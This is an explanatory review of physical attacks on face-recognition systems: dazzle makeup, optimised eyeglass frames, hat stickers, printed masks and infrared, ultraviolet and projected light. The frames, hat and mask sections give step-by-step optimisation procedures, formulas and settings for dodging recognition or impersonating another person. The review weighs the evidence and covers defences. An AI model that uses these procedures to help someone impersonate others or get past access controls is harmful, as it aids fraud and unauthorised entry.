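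Harvey says people who report that CV Dazzle "doesn't work" have probably tried an old pattern on a new algorithm. Since 2016, he has advised against using the first five looks. He considers CV Dazzle a strategy, like military camouflage, which has different patterns for different terrain. Each look has to suit the wearer, the algorithm and the surroundings, and it works only until the algorithm changes. The same limit applies to a fabric pattern of false faces that he designed as a decoy for Viola-Jones.

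In 2020, he presented Looks 6 and 7, designed to defeat neural face recognition by disrupting the geometric relationships between parts of the face. They are intended for dodging at the recognition step, which is a different task from blocking detection.

The strategy is sound in principle, and later researchers have used gradients to compute makeup for a particular wearer. But only a specific look can be tested, and Harvey gives no success rates for the 2020 looks. He says readers should dismiss any article about such makeup that does not name the algorithm. By that standard, his description of the new looks is incomplete, because he names a type of network but no particular model.

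### Tests on newer systems

Independent tests of dazzle-style makeup are small. In *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, Noever and McKee (2024) submitted pictures of CV Dazzle and other bold makeup to BetaFace, a commercial service, which detected a face in all of them. They also report that subtler dark lines near a man's eyebrows and nose prevented detection, but an image generator had produced both the man and his face paint, so this result is not evidence that real makeup would work.

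Blink Identity's *Defeating Facial Recognition Technology* describes a test in which an employee recreated six of Harvey's looks on a colleague. The system matched three of them to his stored face every time, two more than half the time, and one only with real difficulty. It eventually matched all six, although some took about ten attempts. Looks that covered more of the face failed to match more often. Two glittery designs of the kind worn by sports fans matched every time. The company sells face recognition, so it has an interest in showing that its product works, and the test involved one man and an amateur makeup artist.

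Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues painted three designs on their own faces and tested them on two neural recognisers in 2021 (*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, 2026). One design, made of geometric shapes, succeeded and the other two failed. The team also tried masks, false facial parts and other disguises, and all the successful ones hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

Petrelli and colleagues tested bold patterns printed on face coverings made from tights, but they did not test makeup on volunteers. Thirty-nine people walked towards a camera placed as it would be at a passport gate, and software tried to identify them from a single portrait of each. The table shows how often the software correctly identified the 22 white participants. The groups of nine brown and eight black participants were too small for precise percentages.

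| Pattern on the covering | Best result with recognisers tested in 2023 | QMagFace, tested in 2024 | QMagFace with 3,000 more people in the database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No covering | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Blobs | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |

The coverings were much less effective against QMagFace, a recogniser designed for difficult pictures. The comparison favours the older recognisers, because the first column uses whichever model and settings did best against each pattern. Adding 3,000 people to the database restored much of the coverings' effect, since there were then many more wrong faces to match. The patterns still caused errors in 2024, but the fabric over the face may have contributed as much as the pattern, and makeup leaves more of the face visible.

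### Dazzle at protests

Instructions for dazzle makeup spread on social media during the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will* describes a makeup artist in Pittsburgh who tried to defeat Face ID, the system that unlocks an iPhone. She succeeded only on her fifth attempt, after adding stick-on gems.

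Interest returned in 2025. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* (2025) reports that people shared tutorials during protests against US immigration raids. Dazed's *Can anti-face make-up help you evade AI surveillance?* (2025) describes workshops for activists and another makeup artist who tested her designs with an iPhone. Hair over part of the face, painted false eyes and contrasting colours worked for her.

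Makeup that stops Face ID from unlocking a phone is weak evidence that the same makeup will protect the wearer at a protest. Face ID can refuse access whenever the match is doubtful, but the wearer may still appear near the top of an investigator's list of candidates. Face ID also uses infrared light to measure the shape of the face, which an ordinary street camera cannot do.

None of these reports gives a detection or recognition rate for makeup worn at a protest. Michelle Tylicki, an artist and activist, told Dazed that police photographed her group after they wore dazzle makeup at a coal mine, and that she never heard from the police again. The police may have had other reasons not to pursue the group, or may not have run a face recognition search.

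### The cost of being conspicuous

In *Scramble Face Recognition Tech with CV Dazzle Camouflage*, Meyer (2014) describes wearing dazzle makeup around Washington, D.C. The makeup took him 45 minutes to apply. He concluded that what hides a person from computers makes them "glaringly obvious to other humans" (quoted in One Foot Tsunami, *CV Dazzle*, 2014).

This attention can undo the makeup's benefit. People remember distinctive faces more easily, and a guard watching several screens can follow a brightly painted face from one camera to the next without any software. *Make-Up Classes to Defeat Automated Facial Recognition*, published by an association for people with an exceptional memory for faces, recommends using such people alongside software to counter dazzle makeup. The association stands to gain from that advice, but makeup designed to leave a face visible to people does little to stop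 them from recognising it.

How much attention bold makeup draws depends on who is watching. It attracts little notice at a festival, and nobody may be watching an unattended camera. For most other situations, Harvey suggested a simpler option in 2020, when many people were covering their faces because of the pandemic: "You can just wear a mask now." He had originally advised against masks because some cities banned them. That reason may become more important, since Dazed reported in 2025 that a proposed UK law would let police ban face coverings at protests.

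Some people wear the makeup to be noticed. Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* quotes a member of the Dazzle Club, a group of artists who explored surveillance in public spaces, on "hiding by making ourselves more visible". For these wearers, the makeup can succeed as a protest against face recognition even if the software identifies them.

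## Printed eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) put their perturbation on eyeglass frames because glasses, unlike dazzle makeup, do not make the wearer stand out. The frames were the first well-known wearable with a pattern computed against a neural face recogniser. They wanted frames that bystanders would not notice and that would let a wearer blame the software if it failed to recognise her.

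The team first altered whole faces digitally. Changing the face's pixels by an average of 1.7 fooled the recogniser every time, but printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by an average of 22.9, which would hide such small changes. Changes to the frames can be much larger. The frames cover about 6.5% of the aligned face image, or roughly 3,300 pixels. The team printed the pattern on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, cut it out and stuck it to a real pair of glasses. Printing cost about 22 cents.

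### Computing the colours

Sharif and colleagues had white-box access to VGG-Face, a network trained on 2,622 celebrities. They reused most of its layers in two smaller recognisers, one for ten people and one for 143, and included three of the researchers in both so they could test the frames on themselves. These networks assign a probability to each person on a fixed list and return the most probable one, rather than comparing embeddings.

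Let loss(x, t) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to person t for picture x. To impersonate t, the team solved

minimise over r: [ sum over x in X of loss(x + r, t) ] + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

Here r is the change to the frame region and X is a set of photographs of the wearer. TV penalises abrupt changes of colour, NPS penalises colours that the printer cannot produce, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these penalties (0.15 and 0.25 in the tests). For dodging, the program raises the loss for the wearer's own name instead of lowering the loss for the target's. It works as follows:

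1. Take 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer without the frames.
2. Draw the frames on each photograph in a single colour, such as yellow.
3. Shift the frames by up to three pixels and rotate them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip.
4. Calculate how the total responds to each colour value in the frames, and adjust the colours slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 300 times. With about 30 photographs, this took a laptop roughly four and a half hours.

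Summing the loss over many photographs favours colours that work on all of them. Expectation over transformation, published a year later, does something similar with simulated views.

The smoothness penalty is the total variation of the pattern:

TV(r) = sum over i, j of √[ (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² ].

Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right. In a single row of pixels, the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a total variation of 0.3, while 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 have a total variation of 0.9. Smooth patterns look more natural, and a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately.

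The non-printability score of a colour c is

NPS(c) = product over p in P of |c − p|,

where P is a set of colours that the printer can produce. Because the distances are multiplied, the score is zero if c matches any one of the printable colours. With only two printable greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.2 scores 0 and a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To find P, the researchers printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 representative colours. They also recorded how the printer changed each colour, and corrected for this before printing.

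### Three wearers in a windowless room

The three wearers were Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, all members of the team. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each figure in the table comes from 30 to 50 photographs. An impersonation counts in the last column only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one.

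| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bauer | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 | 97.2% | Mahmood Sharif | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Sharif, larger frames | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
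| Sharif | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In digital tests on the same two networks, the frames succeeded in every attempt at both dodging and impersonation. When people wore the frames, dodging succeeded 96% of the time on average, and impersonation 68%, or 54% with the thresholds. Impersonation worked either most of the time or hardly at all, depending on the wearer and the target.

The table omits the weakest result, which was Sharif's attempt to dodge the ten-person network. He failed in every photograph with normal-size frames, and his success rate reached 80% only with frames that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs.

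The 2016 test did not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing glasses at all. All the photographs without frames were classified correctly, but there was no control with plain frames. When the team later added ordinary frame designs to photographs digitally, a similar 143-person network misidentified 26.9% of them. Plain glasses alone are therefore unlikely to explain the others' success rates near 100%, but they may have helped.

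The team also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its model. Their program started with 25 randomly coloured frames, read the three most likely names and their scores for each, and moved the colours towards the best results so far. All four impersonations worked, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, so limiting the number of queries would not reliably have stopped them. These frames existed only in the image files. For dodging, some randomly coloured frames worked without any optimisation.

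### Frames designed by a generator

The 2016 patterns were blotchy and worked only in steady light. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) replaced the direct search for colours with a neural network that designs frames. The method builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that fool a second network, the discriminator, as the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

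The team trained the discriminator on 16,680 pictures of frames, which they made by transferring the patterns of real glasses onto one fixed shape and adjusting the colours to suit the printer. They then added the face recogniser as a third network, with its parameters fixed. They weighted each update one quarter towards making the frames look real and three quarters towards making the recogniser misidentify the wearer. Training on real designs replaced the hand-written penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours.

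For the physical test, the same three researchers wore 3D-printed glasses with the patterns stuck to the front, and moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The team had trained the program on photographs with similar movements. They tested four recognisers, two based on VGG-Face and two on OpenFace, a much smaller network. One of each pair was trained on ten people and the other on 143. The recognisers' training pictures now included faces with ordinary glasses. The table shows each wearer's results, averaged over the four recognisers.

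| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |

Across all three wearers, the success rate for dodging rose from 67% with the older method to 97% with the newer one, but almost all of the improvement came from Sharif, for whom the older method had nearly always failed. Without him, the two methods would have looked about equally good at dodging.

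The impersonation figures overstate the chance of passing as one particular person. If the generator failed with one randomly chosen target, the team tried another, up to four in all, and the averages include only the last target.

The team also trained the generator to allow for changes in lighting, using measurements of how the printed colours changed as a lamp brightened the room from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging then succeeded in 96% of images and impersonation in 61%. Without the lighting model, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

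The effect of head angle depended on the recogniser. Turning or tilting the head by ten degrees roughly halved the odds of fooling the VGG networks, but tilting it up or down by ten degrees tripled the odds of fooling OpenFace. Nobody varied the distance to the camera, which changes as a person walks through a station.

Frames can also work for people whose photographs the designer never had. In a digital test, the team trained generators on photographs of 100 people and selected ten pairs of frames. For 92% to 94% of the remaining people, at least one of the ten pairs prevented recognition. But the researchers picked the pairs that did best on the test photographs, so pairs chosen in advance would probably do worse.

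The frames were less effective against networks they were not designed to fool. Of the images in which worn frames had fooled a VGG network, 44% to 52% also fooled the OpenFace network trained on the same people. Of those that had fooled an OpenFace network, 20% to 28% also fooled the corresponding VGG network. Ordinary glasses fooled the OpenFace networks 14% to 22% of the time, so the printed pattern may not account for all of the frames' success against them.

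To test whether the designs looked real, Sharif and colleagues showed pictures of frames to 301 people online. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the generator's printed designs and 34% of those from the 2016 method. They saw flat pictures of the frames alone, so the study does not measure whether a guard would notice the frames on someone's face.

### Digital noise and frames on the same recognisers

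Tong, Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation in *FACESEC* (2021). They added PGD noise capped at 8/255 to photographs of 100 people, and separately added frames whose colours could change without limit. Both attacks were digital, so the frames did not have to work when printed. The table shows how often each attack stopped five recognisers from identifying the person correctly. ArcFace is a newer design than VGGFace or FaceNet.

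| Recogniser | Noise, white-box | Frames, white-box | Noise, black-box | Frames, black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace | 94% | 99% | 40% | 23% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 83% | 13% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 100% | 87% | 6% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% | 99% | 87% | 9% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 96% | 98% | 81% | 3% |

Frames were as effective as noise over the whole face when the attacker had full access to the target model, but usually failed otherwise. The black-box attacker in this test computed the pattern on the four other model designs, trained on different photographs of the same 100 people. Knowing the target's design helped far more than knowing its training photographs. For FaceNet, knowing the design raised the frames' success rate from 13% to 90%, while knowing the photographs raised it only to 16%.

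The recognisers in the table choose from a fixed list of names, as Sharif's did. Tong and colleagues also tested the more common kind of system, which compares two embeddings and applies a threshold. Against these systems, the black-box frames prevented a match in 79% of attempts on VGGFace, compared with 26% for noise, but the rates were about equal on FaceNet (54% and 55%). One likely reason is that dodging a threshold only requires a low enough similarity score, while dodging a fixed list requires somebody else to score higher. Any frame that covers part of the face also lowers the score, so the pattern may contribute little to some of these successes.

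The test probably overstated how well the noise works, because the researchers added it after aligning the faces, when resampling could no longer weaken it.

### Training a recogniser to resist frames

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training a face recogniser to resist digital noise also helps it resist eyeglass frames. They tried two defences designed for noise on a version of VGG-Face that recognised ten celebrities with 98.9% accuracy. They added the white-box frames to the photographs digitally.

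The first defence was adversarial training with PGD. One network trained this way still classified 73.6% of photographs correctly under noise capped at 8/255, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. Against frames, accuracy fell below 40% after enough optimisation steps, even with the best version of the training. The network trained with that version also recognised fewer than 70% of unperturbed faces.

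The second defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and uses the most common classification. It worked well against the type of noise it was designed for, keeping 83.0% accuracy in one test at a noise level that reduced the ordinary network to 3.2%. Its accuracy against frames was below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak, and was often close to zero.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Resisting perturbations may be too hard for these networks, or the training may have prepared them for the wrong kind of change. The good results against noise support the second explanation.

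Their own defence trains the network on rectangles instead:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle, covering about 10% of the image, over the photograph and find the position where it most increases the network's loss.
2. Fix the rectangle there and use PGD to fill it with the most damaging pattern, allowing changes of up to half the colour range.
3. Train the network to give the right name for the altered photograph, and repeat with new photographs.

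Trying every position for the rectangle is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising ones. The rectangle stands for any object that covers part of a face, so it does not have to resemble glasses. Training with it made the network far more resistant to eyeglass frames than either noise defence did.

The method does not protect every recogniser, or protect against every accessory. When Tong and colleagues retrained their five recognisers with it, VGGFace correctly identified more than 70% of faces with adversarial frames, but FaceNet gained considerably less protection. Coloured grids on face masks still defeated four of the five retrained recognisers in more than 70% of attempts. An operator therefore has to test a defence against each kind of accessory as well as against noise.

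### Near-infrared cameras

Cohen and Sharif (2023) found in *Accessorize in the Dark* that printed frames can also fool systems that recognise faces under near-infrared light, which people cannot see and which lets the systems work in the dark. Researchers had suspected that these systems would be harder to fool, because their images have one channel instead of three colour channels and vary less with the room's lighting.

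Their recognisers compare the embedding of a near-infrared picture with embeddings of ordinary photographs. For dodging, the program chooses the pattern δ that maximises

−cos(f(x + δ), g_own) + max over others c of cos(f(x + δ), g_c),

where f turns a picture into an embedding, g_own is the wearer's stored embedding and g_c is another person's. The first term moves the wearer away from her own photograph, and the second moves her towards whoever is currently the closest wrong match.

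The printability penalty is simpler than in 2016 because the pattern is grey. A near-infrared camera recorded the printed greys only as values between about 40 and 180 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the penalty for each pixel is its distance outside that range. A value of 200, for example, has a penalty of 20.

Three people wore the frames in a dark room, and the researchers took ten photographs for each test. Against five undefended recognisers, dodging worked in 148 of 150 photographs and impersonation in 129 of 150. Against a sixth recogniser, trained with Wu and colleagues' rectangles, dodging still worked in 29 of 30 photographs, but impersonation was harder. One wearer passed as the target in all ten photographs, another in one and the third in none.

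Transfer again depended on how similar the recognisers were. Frames made for one version of LightCNN, a network often used for near-infrared recognition, prevented up to 63% of correct identifications by other versions. Against ResNeSt, a different design, the same frames succeeded at most 13% of the time.

Cohen and Sharif mention Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as near-infrared systems, but tested only research networks. A flat pattern on a pair of glasses would also barely change the face shape that Face ID measures. For operators who need protection immediately, the researchers suggest having staff check that people aren't wearing anything on their faces. This is expensive, but it works against any pattern and is practical at a border gate where travellers already stop.

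### Frames against newer recognisers

Wang and colleagues write in their 2024 survey that the 2016 eyeglass-frame method was ineffective against state-of-the-art recognisers, and cite a study of stickers worn on hats. The FACESEC results show that frames computed for ArcFace can still defeat it when the attacker has full access, but those frames were never printed.

Later designers have tried to make the patterns transfer better between models. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) uses image-generating networks to find patterns for the frames, which end up resembling parts of a face. It tests them on FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace, and on the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun.

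Other researchers have moved from glasses to larger patches and stickers, partly because frames offer so little space, according to a 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues. The survey also describes Physical AX, a method that succeeds more often than a patch alone because it adds faint noise over the whole face. Someone in front of a camera could use only the patch, not the noise.

There is little recent evidence on printed frames. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports physical patches that evade face recognition, tested with volunteers in a controlled setting. This suggests that newer recognisers are still vulnerable to printed patterns, but a patch can cover parts of the face that frames leave bare. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical methods, though more robust and transferable, often require special equipment or a separate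 computation for each person. The 2016 frames were cheap to print, but designing them also required dozens of photographs of the wearer, hours of computing and full access to the recogniser.

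## Hat stickers, printed face masks and worn lamps

Hats and face masks have more room for a pattern than eyeglass frames, and bystanders are used to seeing both. A worn lamp changes the image by shining light onto the face or into the camera, and cameras record some light that people cannot see.

### A paper rectangle on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019) wanted something easier to make than eyeglass frames, which have to be cut into a complicated shape. In *AdvHat*, they printed a colour rectangle on paper and stuck it to the front of a hat. They used it for dodging, with white-box access to the recogniser, a public version of ArcFace.

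A flat sticker curves when someone puts it on a hat. Komkov and Petiushko model the curve as a parabola, z = a · u². Here u is how far a point lies to the side of the sticker's middle, z is how far back it lies, and a sets how sharply the paper bends. Paper does not stretch, so a point's distance x from the middle of the flat sticker must equal its distance along the curve:

x = (u/2) · √(1 + 4a²u²) + (1/4a) · ln(2au + √(1 + 4a²u²)).

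On a sticker 20 centimetres wide, each edge starts 10 centimetres from the middle. If a is 0.05, bending leaves the edge 8.9 centimetres to the side of the middle and 4 centimetres behind it. To a distant camera in front, details at the edges look about a quarter narrower than details in the middle, and the designer has to allow for this.

The program works as follows:

1. Bend the sticker and tilt it to match the slope of the hat.
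2. Draw it on a large photograph of the wearer in the hat.
3. Align the face and shrink the picture to 112 by 112 pixels.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between this picture's embedding and the wearer's stored embedding, and add a small penalty for abrupt colour changes, as with the eyeglass frames.
5. Adjust the colours to lower the total, averaged over copies with slightly different bends, tilts and positions, and repeat.

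Drawing the sticker directly on the small picture would be faster but less accurate. When a real system shrinks a photograph, it blends the colours along the sticker's edges with those beside them, and the simulation has to do the same.

The lower the sticker sat, the better it worked, so the wearers pulled their hats down to their eyes. Many of the finished patterns look like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko think this is because eyebrows are important for recognising a face.

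Ten people aged 5 to 36 tested the stickers, with a separate sticker for each. Each person's stored embedding was compared with a photograph of them in the plain hat and then with one in the hat with the sticker. For eight people, the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5. The other two were children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. With the sticker on, only one of the ten still had a similarity above 0.2.

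Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because operators choose different thresholds. ArcFace's threshold ranges from 0.328 to 0.823 on one standard test, and nine of the ten wearers would have avoided a match even at 0.328. In almost every case, at least one of 1,000 other people scored higher than the wearer, so the wearer would not have come first on an investigator's list.

The photographs in the plain hat rule out the hat itself as the explanation. There is no result for a blank sticker, but one on a hat covers no skin and would probably have little effect.

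Four of the wearers also posed in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The stickers became less effective but still lowered the similarity. It stayed below 0.2 when the wearers leaned forward, which shows the camera more of the sticker, and rose gradually as they lifted their heads. The sticker may therefore work better against a camera mounted above head height than against one at face level. Komkov and Petiushko consider the sample too small for firm conclusions, and they tested only still photographs.

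### One printed mask for every wearer

In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues computed a single pattern for all wearers and printed it on a fabric face mask. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a mask was unlikely to attract attention.

A mask follows the shape of the face, so the team simulated it in three dimensions:

1. Find the landmarks of the face in a photograph and use them to position the mask.
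2. Estimate the depth of each part of the face.
3. Unwrap the face and the mask onto a flat map, much as a cartographer flattens a globe, so that each point on the mask has a matching point on the face.
4. Shift and rotate the mask slightly, and vary its brightness, contrast and noise.
5. Combine the two maps and turn the result back into an ordinary picture.

The program then adjusts the mask's colours M to minimise

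the average over x and θ of [ (cos(f(R(M, x, θ)), e) + 1) / 2 ] + λ · TV(M).

R draws the mask on photograph x with random variations θ, f is the recogniser, e is the stored embedding of the person in the photograph, and TV is the penalty for abrupt colour changes. The team used 500 photographs of 100 people, half of them women. The same mask has to work on all of them, so it cannot depend on the features of one face.

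The finished pattern resembles the lower half of a man's face, even when the team used only photographs of women. In digital tests on other people, the pattern lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 without a mask to about 0.1. A mask made for one person lowered the similarity by only about 0.1 more.

#### Thirty people in a corridor

For the physical test, 15 men and 15 women walked along a corridor towards a surveillance camera seven times each, once without a mask and once with each of six masks. The team used the same version of ArcFace for recognition as they had used to compute the pattern. They set the threshold at 0.38, at which the system wrongly accepted 1% of comparisons between different people in masks. The table shows the percentage of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant.

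| Worn on the face | Frames with a correct match |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 74.8% |
| Plain blue disposable mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with randomly coloured pixels | 54.8% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.6% |

The system reported someone's identity only if it recognised them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames. It identified 1 of the 30 people wearing the adversarial fabric mask and at least 25 of the 30 wearing each ordinary or control mask. A plain mask reduced the number of usable frames but hid few people, so Harvey's 2020 suggestion to "just wear a mask" would not have helped most of these participants.

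The controls make this stronger evidence than most tests of worn patterns provide. Random colours worked no better than plain blue, so a busy pattern alone does not explain the result. A photograph of someone else's mouth and chin produced part of the effect, but the computed pattern worked far better.

Petrelli and colleagues' own masks did not prevent recognition, which they say contradicts the corridor result. But they suggest that the computed pattern matters more than the object that carries it. If so, the two results are compatible, because ordinary masks also did poorly in the corridor.

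#### What an operator can do about masks

The plain mask might have been better at preventing recognition if the stored embeddings had come only from ordinary photographs. Zolfi and colleagues also drew a standard mask on each participant's reference photographs and averaged the embeddings of the masked and unmasked versions. In a digital test on other people, this raised the average similarity for faces in a blue mask from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowered it for bare faces by only 0.05. An operator can do this without taking new photographs.

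Software can also remove the adversarial pattern. When the team digitally drew a plain blue mask over the adversarial one in the corridor videos, the share of frames with a correct match rose from 5.7% to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for a real blue mask. The software only has to locate the mask, whatever its pattern, so even a perfect pattern would then protect the wearer no better than an ordinary mask.

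### Infrared light

Most camera sensors register wavelengths from 400 to 1,000 nanometres, but people see only up to about 700, according to *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Light between 700 and 1,000 nanometres is near-infrared. The red, green and blue parts of a sensor all respond to it, but not equally, so it appears pale purple in a colour picture.

In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues used this difference by fitting infrared lamps to the peak of a cap so that the light fell on the wearer's face. One experimenter wore the cap and turned his head in front of a camera for five seconds. The software found no face in any frame, so it passed no images to the recogniser.

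Impersonation required weaker light in particular places. The team modelled each patch of light as a soft purple disc and searched for positions, sizes and brightnesses that would make the experimenter's embedding resemble a target's. The recogniser, FaceNet, measures distance instead of similarity, and a distance below 1.242 counted as the same person.

| Target | Without the cap | Simulated light | With the cap |
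| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.95 | 1.23 |

All four attempts succeeded, the last one narrowly. But the researchers had drawn the targets from people whose faces were already similar to the experimenter's, with distances below 1.4. The experimenter could also spend up to ten minutes adjusting the lamps while watching the distance change on a screen, which a person at a locked door cannot do.

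A larger study used only simulated light, with photographs of three volunteers as attackers. The search succeeded for 73% to 76% of targets when the recogniser's measured distance between the attacker's and target's faces was between 1.242 and 1.4, but for only 14% to 19% when it was between 1.55 and 1.7. The "over 70%" success rate in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to pairs of people whose faces are already similar by the recogniser's measure.

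#### Risk to eyes and skin

Zhou and colleagues estimated that the lamps could deliver about 2,100 watts per square metre to the skin, roughly 50% more than sunlight. They did not recruit volunteers because of the possible medical risk, and the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. They say it is unclear whether long exposure would injure the eyes or skin. People can't see infrared light, so they may not squint or look away as they would from a bright visible lamp.

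Wang and colleagues also criticise the cap for placing strong lamps about three inches from the eyes. Their own device is a pair of glasses with a low-power infrared laser that points at the camera, away from the wearer. They describe it as safe, and their university's laser safety committee approved the experiments. That approval covers only use in a controlled laboratory. In a crowd, the beam could reach other people.

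A weak laser beam leaves the wearer recognisable, and a strong one overexposes the picture until the software finds no face. Dodging recognition while the software still detects a face works only in a narrow range between the two. When five people each tried 190 settings against FaceNet, an average of 18, or about 9%, succeeded. The team therefore uses simulations to choose settings in advance. They designed the glasses for someone standing 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera, as at an access gate, so the results are weak evidence of how the glasses would perform against a camera across a station hall.

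#### Which cameras filter it out

Zhou and colleagues say many high-end cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but every laptop and phone camera they tried, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s, detected the light. Surveillance cameras often need infrared to work at night, so their operators cannot simply block it. As another defence, software can flag pictures that show purple patches on a face.

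Daylight can also weaken the effect. Petrelli and colleagues made glasses that shone infrared light at the camera, but the glasses failed in daylight with one of the cameras they tried. A filter in that camera may have caused the failure, or the daylight may have overwhelmed the lamps.

Better face detectors are also a problem for these devices. Wang and colleagues ran MTCNN and RetinaFace on published pictures of people wearing the Privacy Visor, an earlier pair of glasses with infrared lamps, and both detectors found the faces.

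### Ultraviolet light

In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) mounted ultraviolet lamps on a hat, a method they call UVHat. Their program models the head as a curved surface, simulates lamps at different positions on it, and uses reinforcement learning to choose the power, wavelength and shooting distance. They report that UVHat works from several angles and has a substantially higher black-box success rate than earlier methods.

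Ultraviolet light has wavelengths below 400 nanometres, outside the range that Wang and colleagues give for most sensors. According to a forum post by Andrea B. (2019), *paper about using uv for facial recognition*, Samartzidis, Siegmund and colleagues photographed faces in ultraviolet using a sensor that responds from 300 nanometres, a filter that blocks visible light, and a quartz lens. An ordinary camera would probably record much less ultraviolet light.

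Petrelli and colleagues found that glasses with eight ultraviolet lamps reliably prevented recognition by ordinary cameras in the laboratory under several kinds of lighting. The lamps may also have given off some violet light, which ordinary cameras do register. The team did not test the glasses on volunteers because the frame was bulky and needed wires and a large battery.

Ultraviolet light can burn skin and injure the surface of the eye. The danger depends on the wavelength, the strength and the length of exposure, so a lamp setting that works against a camera may not be safe for the wearer or people nearby.

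### Visible light from a hat or a projector

Petrelli and colleagues replaced the invisible lamps with visible ones that were safer and easier to wear. Their "halo hat" is a straw hat with white lights under the brim. Another hat shines moving coloured lights on the face, and a pair of glasses shines white light at the camera. These devices were tested alongside the patterned face coverings. The table shows how often software correctly identified the 22 white participants in that test, using the best recogniser and settings for each case.

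| Device | 2023, lights off | 2023, lights on | 2024, lights off | 2024, lights on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halo hat | 82% | 55% | 91% | 45% |
| Hat with coloured lights | 64% | 68% | 100% | 76% |
| Glasses with white light | 73% | 59% | 86% | 73% |

In 2024, the halo hat was the most effective disguise for these participants, ahead of the patterned coverings, and newer recognisers did no better against it than older ones. It was much less useful for others, as the software identified all nine brown participants and seven of the eight black participants with the lights on. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that bright light hides the contours of pale faces but makes the features of darker faces clearer. The groups are too small to measure the difference precisely.

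A projector can cast a detailed picture instead of an even glow. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* describes an early version of this attack, using a projector and an ordinary web camera. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a projector for impersonation and say that it can switch quickly between targets.

To predict the colour that a camera will record at each point on the face, they combine the projector's light, natural light and the skin's reflection. In simplified form, the calculation is

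colour = sum over wavelengths of [ (projector + daylight) × skin reflectance × colour response ].

The *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) predicts colours using a reflectance curve for Asian skin, so the predictions may be less accurate for other people. The optimisation uses these predictions together with a neural network that imitates a camera's processing.

The formula also shows why projection works badly in bright places. A projector can only add light. If the surrounding light gives a point on the cheek a brightness of 100 and the projector adds 30, the projected pattern raises the brightness by 30%. If the surrounding light becomes ten times brighter, the same projector raises the brightness by only 3%.

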